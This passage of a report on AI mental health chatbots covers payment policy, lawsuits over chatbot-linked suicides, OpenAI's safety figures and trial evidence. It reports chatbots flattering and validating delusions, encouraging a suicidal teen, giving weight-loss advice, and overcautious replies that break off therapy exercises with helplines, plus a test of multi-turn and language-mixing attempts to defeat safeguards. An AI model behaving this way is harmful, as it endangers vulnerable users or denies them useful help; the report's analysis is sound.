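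These codes give a reviewed company a route to Medicare payment that the maker of a wellness chatbot cannot get, but how much the company will earn from it is uncertain. CMS set no national price for the software and left pricing to the regional contractors that process Medicare claims. Clinicians have to buy the software before billing for it, and they may hesitate without knowing how much Medicare will reimburse. Most people on Medicare are also over 65, and people that age rarely use chatbots for emotional support, so they may have little interest in treatment software either.

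A newer Medicare programme, ACCESS, is a ten-year model that pays digital health companies according to how well patients do, rather than for each service (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). It began in July 2026 and covers behavioural health and several physical conditions. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that it will expand to substance use disorder, the condition Pear's first app treated.

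The FDA's TEMPO pilot is tied to ACCESS and can take up to 40 companies, about ten of them in behavioural health. The FDA named the first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, in July 2026. Limbic, SonderMind and Cadence, which makes a tool for managing high blood pressure, also joined. SonderMind's app is for adults with anxiety or depression who are also in therapy or taking medication, and MedTech Dive reports that it is not meant for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says that providers must obtain enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device.

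FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses being tested. It is too early to know whether patients benefit, since ACCESS began only in July. Even if Medicare pays only for results, it could still pay for useless products. Unless it compares participants with similar patients who do not use the product, it could reward a company for recoveries that the software did not cause, which is the same problem that before-and-after studies have.

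The two Medicare policies also give companies conflicting incentives. The 2025 codes require a company to get authorisation before clinicians can bill for its software, while TEMPO and ACCESS let it reach paying patients first and seek authorisation later. Delaying authorisation helps a start-up that cannot afford a large trial, but it reduces the advantage of a competitor that has already paid for one.

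Germany has tried provisional payment for longer. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe digital health applications, known as DiGA, and the statutory insurers that cover about nine in ten residents must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides which apps join the official list. An app can join permanently if its maker has shown a benefit, or for a year if early data are promising and the maker is completing a study. The institute can extend that period by another year.

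According to the national association of statutory insurers, 68 apps had joined the list by the end of 2024, only 12 of which had shown a benefit from the start. About ten had since left, and most of the rest had gained permanent listings. During the first year, makers largely set their own prices, which averaged about €541 for a course of treatment, usually three months. After negotiations with insurers, the average fell to about €226. The price of Somnio, an insomnia app, fell from €464 to about €225. Pear charged about $899 for Somryst. In total, the insurers had spent about €234 million.

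Under the German scheme, insurers must pay for any listed app, which removes the obstacle that hurt Pear most. Unlike the FDA's wellness policy, the scheme also sets a deadline for proving a benefit. But insurers pay the highest prices when the evidence is weakest, and they have paid for apps that later left the list without showing a benefit. The insurers' association has an interest in lower prices, but a fall of more than half after negotiation suggests that many of the opening prices were too high. Many of the trials behind the listings compared the app with usual care or a waitlist, so a permanent listing does not always answer Torous's objection.

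### When review does not pay

A company gains financially from seeking review only if the stronger claim brings in more than the review costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial and review cost $30 million, and that a company earns $10 million a year from an app that "supports restful sleep". If being allowed to say the app "treats chronic insomnia" raises earnings to $12 million a year, the company needs 15 years to recover the cost, and by then the software will be obsolete. If insurers pay only for the reviewed product and earnings rise to $40 million a year, the company recovers the cost in one year.

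Pear and Akili paid for trials and regulatory review and accepted limits on what they could claim, but insurers rarely paid more for an authorised product. A wellness company could make nearly the same promise in softer words and start selling immediately. That choice made sense for each company, but together these companies left buyers with few tested products. The next founder would also have less reason to run a trial, particularly after seeing Alison Darcy's company, Woebot, stop pursuing FDA authorisation.

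In 1962, Congress required every drug maker to prove that its drugs were effective, which gave companies that paid for good trials some protection from those that did not. The FDA could remove a drug that failed its review, along with unapproved copies, so a tested drug did not have to compete indefinitely with untested versions of the same medicine. Makers of digital therapeutics have no such protection from wellness chatbots that teach the same exercises.

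The comparison has several weaknesses. Removing ineffective drugs took decades, so the protection came slowly. Sellers of supplements such as St John's wort could still compete for some people who might have taken an antidepressant. Drug makers prospered anyway, helped by patents, established prescribing habits and insurers used to paying for medicines. A software company cannot patent the basic exercises of cognitive behavioural therapy, so any rival can copy them.

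The products also differ in how well they work. A doctor can easily explain why someone should pay for an antibiotic that cures an infection rather than a tonic, but Rejoyn's advantage over its sham was small at best. Removing every unreviewed chatbot would leave Rejoyn's maker with fewer competitors, but insurers could still decide that the benefit was too small for the price.

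## What harm have chatbots been linked to?

Families have blamed chatbots for suicides, psychotic episodes and a killing. Researchers and OpenAI have also found chatbots replying badly to people in apparent danger. A chat log can show what a chatbot wrote, but its effect on the user is much harder to prove, so nobody can say how often chatbots make someone's mental health worse.

### Tessa

One well-documented early case involved no known injury. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its staffed helpline but still offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance and tested the program. That May, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, published replies in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight, advice that can make an eating disorder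 worse. NEDA took Tessa offline and acknowledged that the chatbot might have given harmful information. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI features, so users were no longer talking to the program the researchers had tested.

Nobody has shown that Tessa's advice made any particular user ill. But the case is good evidence that an update can undo a safety check. The public learned of the problem only because a user published her screenshots.

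### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long use of Character.AI, where he talked to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that her son's relationship with the chatbots had made him withdraw from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he began writing about self-harm (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to court documents, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it in their final messages. Garcia understood this as encouragement to die, but it could also have been a line in a romantic role-play that the program continued without detecting the danger.

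The defendants asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would support a legal claim. So when Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on 21 May 2025, she made no finding about why Setzer died.

The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, and that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the industry, the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reported. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again.

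Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because under strict product liability a maker can be liable for a defective product even if the maker was not careless. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

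Goldman, a law professor, criticised both parts of the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. The second objection is too broad, because an app can lack an age check whatever its characters say. But it is strong against the claim most relevant to mental health, that a chatbot should have answered a suicidal message differently, because the alleged defect there consists of words.

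Character.AI replied that the judge had not yet ruled on all of its arguments, according to the news site Legal Newsline. She never ruled on all of them in this case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the families in four other cases, from New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not immediately disclose the terms.

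A settlement is neither an admission nor a finding, so the case did not establish that a chatbot caused Setzer's death. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. It acknowledged that people had raised "questions" about how teenagers should use the technology, which is not the same as accepting blame.

### ChatGPT in the courts

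Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT began as a homework aid and became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, and helped him prepare for his death. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users about it.

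On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the software that screens messages had underestimated how serious they were. The company was also trying to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. These admissions were about ChatGPT in general. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and told the court that his misuse of the platform had caused his actions, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

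San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, grouped the Raine case with eleven others so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The original request covered eight of the twelve cases. Five of those eight concerned someone who had died, and in the other three the plaintiffs sued over their own injuries.

The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame features that OpenAI chose, including a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, constant availability, and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users and flatter them). OpenAI could change each of these without banning conversations about distress. But the same features also make the chatbot pleasant for people who come to no harm, so the presence of a feature does not show that it injured anyone.

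By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would mean that strict product liability does not apply. The families could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company had been careless. Under either theory, they must also link the conduct they complain of to the injury.

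KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiles one of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias wrote about suicide. He died six months after OpenAI announced major improvements to how ChatGPT handles such conversations. If the family's account is accurate, serious failures continued after those changes.

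A federal court is hearing a separate claim that ChatGPT contributed to a man's decision to kill his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Like Conway, the judge let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. The states cite suicides and delusions as examples, along with many complaints unrelated to mental health. These deception claims centre on whether OpenAI's safety statements were misleading, so the states may not have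 to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Early patent medicine laws also targeted what sellers told the public.

Some legal scholars oppose strict liability for AI. JURIST quotes John McGinnis of Northwestern University, who argues that courts see the injury but not the wider benefits, and so could discourage systems that do more good than harm. That is a reasonable worry about any new technology, but it assumes a large benefit, which someone would have to demonstrate for mental health chatbots.

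The rise from 12 coordinated cases to 33 shows that more people are suing, but not that chatbots are becoming more dangerous, because publicity and specialist law firms also bring in new plaintiffs.

### What OpenAI has counted

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. OpenAI gave only percentages, so the numbers of users below are rough calculations based on the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time. The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations.

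| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't simply be added together.

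The figure of more than a million suicidal users counts people in apparent danger who were using ChatGPT, though news reports often presented it as a measure of the damage ChatGPT does. Hospital emergency departments also see many suicidal patients, most of whom were suicidal before they arrived. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. Some suicidal users' conversations with ChatGPT may have helped them. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these users afterwards, and what would have happened if they had talked to someone else or to nobody.

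OpenAI's estimate could also be higher or lower than the true number. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system because the conversations it is looking for are rare. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide. A system that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag about 190 people, more than half of them by mistake, and would miss ten people who are in danger.

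Even a small rate of bad replies could affect many people. OpenAI reported that its October update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it did not publish the rate before or after, so outsiders can't work out how common such replies still are. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

The test scores are more specific, but OpenAI defined a good reply and designed the tests. It also chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate on suicide does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The August scores are more worrying. The model OpenAI offered the public until the update met the company's own standard in only about a quarter of the hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms.

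OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare replies, and they found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from the earlier GPT-4o. Clinicians rating the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should write. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that scores on a separate set of tests, for messages expressing an intention to self-harm, rose from 0.874 to 0.933 out of 1.

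### Tests on invented patients

Outside researchers can test a chatbot by sending it messages from an invented patient and grading the replies. This puts no one in danger, and because every chatbot gets the same messages, the results are easier to compare than anecdotes. These tests can show that a chatbot will produce a dangerous reply under certain conditions, but not how often real users meet those conditions or what happens to them next.

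The best-known example is *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025). To measure stigma, they gave models short descriptions of people with mental health conditions and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with that person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 75% of the time. Both showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. It is unclear how far this affects users, since a model can give stigmatising answers to a questionnaire and still reply kindly to a patient.

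In their second test, Moore and colleagues sent the models messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The models replied appropriately at most 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists given the same messages. In one scenario, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked an apparently factual question that hinted at suicide. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then answered the question. Chatbots sold for therapy also made such mistakes.

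Short exchanges may miss problems that develop over time, and developers have since replaced the models that Moore and colleagues tested. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to test longer conversations. In one study, EmoAgent, language models played emotionally vulnerable users who talked to popular character-based chatbots. The simulated users' scores for depression or psychosis worsened in 34.4% of the interactions. Nobody knows how closely these scores follow those of a distressed person, so the figure should not be read as a rate of harm to patients.

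JMedEthicBench, a 2026 test, used 50,000 conversations designed to defeat the safeguards of 27 models. Median safety scores fell from 9.5 to 5.0 as the conversations went on, and models with extra medical training were more vulnerable. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The two results are hard to compare because the tests define safety differently and apply different kinds of pressure, but both results support testing long conversations separately. Suhas and colleagues cite another study in which mixing languages within a message raised the success rate of attempts to get past safeguards from 9% to 69%. This could matter for bilingual users, who often mix languages without trying to evade safeguards.

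In a study published in April 2026, Suhas and colleagues argue that training chatbots to be cautious can interfere with treatment. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people rate as helpful and safe. But some effective therapies require a therapist to do things that look neither comforting nor cautious.

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient, guided by a therapist, describes the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress long enough to learn that it is bearable. If the therapist interrupts to calm the patient, for example by asking them to notice objects in the room, the exercise may lose its effect.

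The researchers gave four models 250 scenarios from this treatment at four levels of severity, along with 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and 29 more severe versions of those exercises. Three language models graded the replies. The tested models nearly always acknowledged the patient's feelings, scoring between about 0.91 and 1.00. But at the highest severity, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for whether the reply was therapeutically appropriate, and two scored zero for following the treatment's procedure. The tested models calmed patients mid-exercise, offered false reassurance, inserted crisis helplines, or refused to challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm.

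In the cognitive behavioural exercises, one model completed 92% of the task in ordinary cases but 71% in the more severe ones. The most advanced model's score for keeping safety messages from disrupting the exercise fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

These large differences expose a weakness in tests that reward a chatbot for being warm and mentioning a helpline. But "clinically harmful" is a strong term for what the study measured, departure from a treatment procedure. No patients took part, so the study could not show that anyone got worse. The graders were also language models, which may miss some of the same problems as the models they graded. To show that safety training was the cause, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without that training.

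A therapist who lets a patient stay distressed has assessed the patient first and can step in if something goes wrong, but a chatbot usually can't do either. For someone alone at night with a general-purpose chatbot, stopping the exercise and offering a helpline may therefore be the right choice, even if it would be poor therapy in a clinic. The families suing OpenAI complain that ChatGPT intervened too little, while Suhas and colleagues found that models intervened too much. Both can be right, because the correct reply depends on who the user is and who else is looking after them.

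### Delusions and dependence

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions developed or grew during long conversations with chatbots. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. The press calls this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. A plausible explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a strange idea, adds detail to it and is available all night, while a friend would probably express doubt or need to sleep.

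*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her doctors had her chat logs, in which ChatGPT encouraged the idea and assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered after hospital treatment that included antipsychotics. But she had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep, both of which can contribute to psychosis. A single case can show that a chatbot's replies became part of a patient's delusion, but not whether she would have become ill without them.

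*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen et al., 2026) reports a search for similar cases in a Danish psychiatric service's notes on nearly 54,000 patients. The search found a few dozen patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, and others involved suicidal thoughts, mania or eating disorders. Some notes described apparently constructive uses, such as learning about symptoms or easing loneliness.

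The Danish study improves on individual reports because the researchers searched the records of a whole service instead of waiting for striking cases to reach them. It shows that clinicians are seeing the problem in ordinary practice. But dividing the few dozen cases by the 54,000 patients would not give a rate of harm. Many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, and staff who did not ask about chatbots would have had nothing to record. Patients who are becoming paranoid may also use chatbots more, so the illness could be driving the chatbot use as well as being driven by it.

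The evidence on dependence has a similar problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The study randomly assigned text or voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. Because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

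### Why nobody knows the rate of harm

No authority counts injuries linked to chatbots, and a rate of harm can't be calculated without that count. The maker of a cleared device such as Rejoyn must report serious problems to the FDA, but a company whose chatbot isn't regulated as a medical device has no such duty. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but those reports won't count injuries. For now, cases become public mainly when a family sues, a journalist investigates or a doctor writes a report. These cases are likely to be more severe than most and to have more complete chat logs.

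The number of people at risk is just as uncertain. Surveys record who uses chatbots for support but don't reliably measure how ill those people are. OpenAI's figures cover only its own users over one period. Other companies would have to publish estimates made the same way before anyone could add them up.

Without a comparison group, even a complete count of deaths among users would not show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. Pew found that one in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support. If one in ten people who die by suicide did too, nearly 5,000 users would die that way each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered users' risk by a tenth, that number would change by about 500. A few dozen lawsuits are consistent with either an increase or a decrease. Chatbots could reduce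 deaths overall while contributing to some, so an average benefit would not disprove an individual family's claim.

Harm was easier to trace to patent medicines than it is to chatbots. A chemist could find morphine in a soothing syrup, and doctors knew what morphine did to babies. Elixir Sulfanilamide caused kidney failure in people who took it for illnesses such as sore throats. Sore throats rarely lead to kidney failure, so a few deaths were enough to identify the product as the cause. Researchers could then reproduce the poison's effects in animals.

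It is hard to show that a chatbot caused a suicide or psychosis, because both have many causes and often develop before a person uses a chatbot. No two users have the same conversation, and a sentence that harms one may not affect another. Researchers can't test a chatbot's words on animals, and the company may have withdrawn the version of the model that wrote them. The closer parallel is Banbar, an inert remedy that diabetics might take in place of insulin, because a chatbot could also do harm by keeping someone from seeking help. Lawyers and researchers who search chat logs for alarming messages would miss this kind of harm, because it would leave none.

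Chatbot investigators have better evidence than patent medicine investigators did in one respect, because a transcript records exactly what the chatbot told the user and when. Researchers can also show that a product caused harm without identifying a harmful chemical, if they can compare enough similar people. Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chats for under-18s allows one such comparison. Researchers could compare the mental health of heavy users just under and just over 18, before and after the change, but they would need the company's records to identify those users.

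## Do AI mental health chatbots help?

In several randomised trials, people who used a chatbot for a few weeks became less depressed than people who got nothing. Results are weaker when chatbots are compared with other activities, and few trials have followed anyone for longer than three months. A chatbot that helps volunteers in a supervised university trial may also do little for someone who downloads a similar product at home. Even a product that is better than nothing may be no better than what its user would otherwise have had, such as a self-help book, a free general-purpose chatbot or a therapist.

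### Trials against a waitlist or a book

The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, in 2017, tested Woebot. Seventy students used either Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations further in the Woebot group, while anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of the field. Some of Woebot's advantage may have come from giving students attention, such as asking about their day, which an e-book does not do. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, was one of the three researchers. The result is of limited use for judging language models because Woebot was then scripted.

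Dartmouth's Therabot chatbot was the first generative-AI product of its kind to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waitlist, then measured symptoms again at eight weeks.

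Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell on average by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. In the depression group, scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waitlist, so people without access improved about half as much as those with it. The difference of 3.7 points is more than twice Rejoyn's advantage on the same questionnaire, but Rejoyn was tested against a sham app, which is a stricter comparison than a waitlist.

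Torous and Cipriani argue that a waitlist trial like this one can establish "feasibility but not efficacy". That is a little strict, because the trial showed that people given Therabot did better than people waiting for it. It could not show whether the therapy techniques mattered. Torous and Cipriani imagine a "digital placebo", perhaps a chatbot that discusses the weather, and ask whether some people would benefit from talking to any chatbot at all.

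The Therabot trial tested the chatbot together with a safety team, which monitored the conversations and could step in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot had replied badly. Someone using a wellness chatbot at home usually has no such protection. According to Dartmouth, the researchers themselves warned that generative AI without clinical oversight can become dangerous in a crisis.

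The result may not carry over to other language models either. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, said his team had first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts. According to the FDA's minutes, those models gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so the team had experts write the training conversations instead.

Some trials recruit people who are not ill. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Flourish, a well-being app with a language-model chatbot called Sunnie. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waitlist and asked the app group to use it at least twice a week. After six weeks, app users reported more positive feelings than the waitlist group, by 0.33 standard deviations, and somewhat greater resilience and sense of belonging. Depression,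 anxiety and stress did not improve significantly, perhaps because most students had little room to improve.

Most of Flourish's favourable results had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is fairly weak evidence in a trial with about fifteen outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the maker and a third holds shares in it, although colleagues without a financial interest led recruitment and data collection. Taken at face value, the findings would support a claim to improve well-being but not to treat depression.

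### Pooling the trials

The newest meta-analysis on generative AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, combined the results of 20 randomised trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations more than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or about one point on the 27-point PHQ-9. A more cautious method widened the interval to include no effect. The advantage for anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

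The researchers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials reported much about safety. Rejoyn's estimated advantage over its sham was also about 0.2 standard deviations, but that estimate deserves more confidence because it came from a blinded trial with a demanding comparison.

Reviews that include scripted chatbots tend to report larger benefits for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. Its eight studies on anxiety showed almost no advantage (0.03). *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, found an advantage of 0.43 for depression. In that review, chatbots that retrieved prepared replies had the most reliable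 effect, while the result for generative chatbots was not statistically significant.

The trials behind these averages had very different results. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials and estimated an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included zero. It also estimated that the true effect of a chatbot in a new, comparable setting would probably lie between a moderate harm of 0.58 and a very large benefit of 1.50. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a particular chatbot will perform like the average one.

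There is little evidence that the benefits last. Suhas and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which the benefit peaked at about eight weeks and no substantial effect remained at three months. However, only two of the 18 trials had a three-month follow-up and one other lasted 16 weeks, according to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews. That is too few trials to establish that the benefit disappears or to support a seller's claim that it lasts.

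### Trials against another activity

A more demanding trial gives the comparison group something useful to do. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a generative-AI therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, in which the user describes a problem and works towards a small step that might improve it. The researchers asked 44 adults to complete nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks and 60 others to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 got neither.

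Both chatbots outperformed no treatment on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 39% of its users completed every session, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users.

One explanation is that a general-purpose chatbot already provides most of what a therapy app offers. Another is that both groups improved because they set aside time for their problems and expected to feel better, since everyone knew which group they were in. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest difference between the two products. Still, the results suggest that a company selling a therapy chatbot should have to show that it works better than both a waitlist and ChatGPT, which many of its customers already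 have.

Pooled results by type of control show a similar gap. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, found that chatbots had an advantage of about 0.41 standard deviations for depression and 0.44 for anxiety when the control group got little or nothing. It found no reliable advantage in two trials that compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, an imitation therapist from the 1960s that mostly turns users' statements back into questions. The estimate for depression slightly favoured ELIZA, but it was so uncertain that MYLO could have been much better or much worse.

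The longest trial tested a chatbot designed to provide maternal health information, not therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. The 400 participants were from racial and ethnic minority groups and were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Researchers randomly assigned them to the chatbot or to monthly deliveries of children's books. After a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety. The chatbot group's depression scores were 0.23 points better on the PHQ-9, and its anxiety scores were 0.10 points worse on a 21-point scale.

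The confidence interval for depression makes an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. But participants did not have to be depressed or anxious to join, and a chatbot built for therapy might have done better. The trial is mainly evidence against the idea that access to a helpful, knowledgeable chatbot will by itself improve people's mental health.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Time of result | Advantage in depression |
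|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 70 | E-book | 2 weeks | 0.44 standard deviations |
| Therabot | 210, in three diagnostic groups | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 3.7 PHQ-9 points in the depression group |
| Flourish | 486 | Waitlist | 6 weeks | Not significant |
| ChatMind | 147, including the ChatGPT group | No treatment | 3 weeks | 0.47 standard deviations |
| ChatGPT | Same trial | No treatment | 3 weeks | 0.44 standard deviations |
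| ChatMind | Same trial | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | Not significant |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 | Children's books | 12 months | Not significant |

The type of control is only one possible reason for the pattern. The trials with the clearest benefits were also shorter, and Therabot's depression group probably started with more severe symptoms than Flourish's students.

### Ash and the missing comparison

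Slingshot AI sells Ash to the public as a wellness chatbot, so a study of its users is closer to ordinary use than the Therabot trial. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they started using Ash. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and the improvements were about as large after a year. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth holds shares as an adviser, and the fifth has a research grant from the company.

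Users' own judgements were even more favourable than their symptom scores. After six weeks, only 10 of the 217 people who answered reported no progress on the goals they had set. Yet the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responders, based on how their depression, anxiety, activity and social support changed over time. Many people evidently felt they were making progress without improving much on those measures.

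The study had no control group, so it cannot separate Ash's effect from natural recovery. Requiring a high symptom score at the start makes this problem worse, because some people qualify when their symptoms are temporarily worse than usual and then return to their usual state.

The Therabot trial gives a rough idea of how much Ash's users might have improved without it. If Hull and colleagues standardised the change using the spread of scores at the start, Ash's users improved by about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9 in ten weeks. People on Therabot's depression waitlist, who were also recruited through Meta advertisements, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without a chatbot. The two samples differ, so this does not show that Ash is useless, but most of the improvement could have happened without it.

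Hull and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say Ash's users did better than control groups in other research, where symptoms typically improved by 16%. Symptoms improved by roughly a quarter among people on Therabot's waitlist, so 16% may be too low a standard. The people in those other control groups also differ from Ash's users in severity, age and reasons for taking part.

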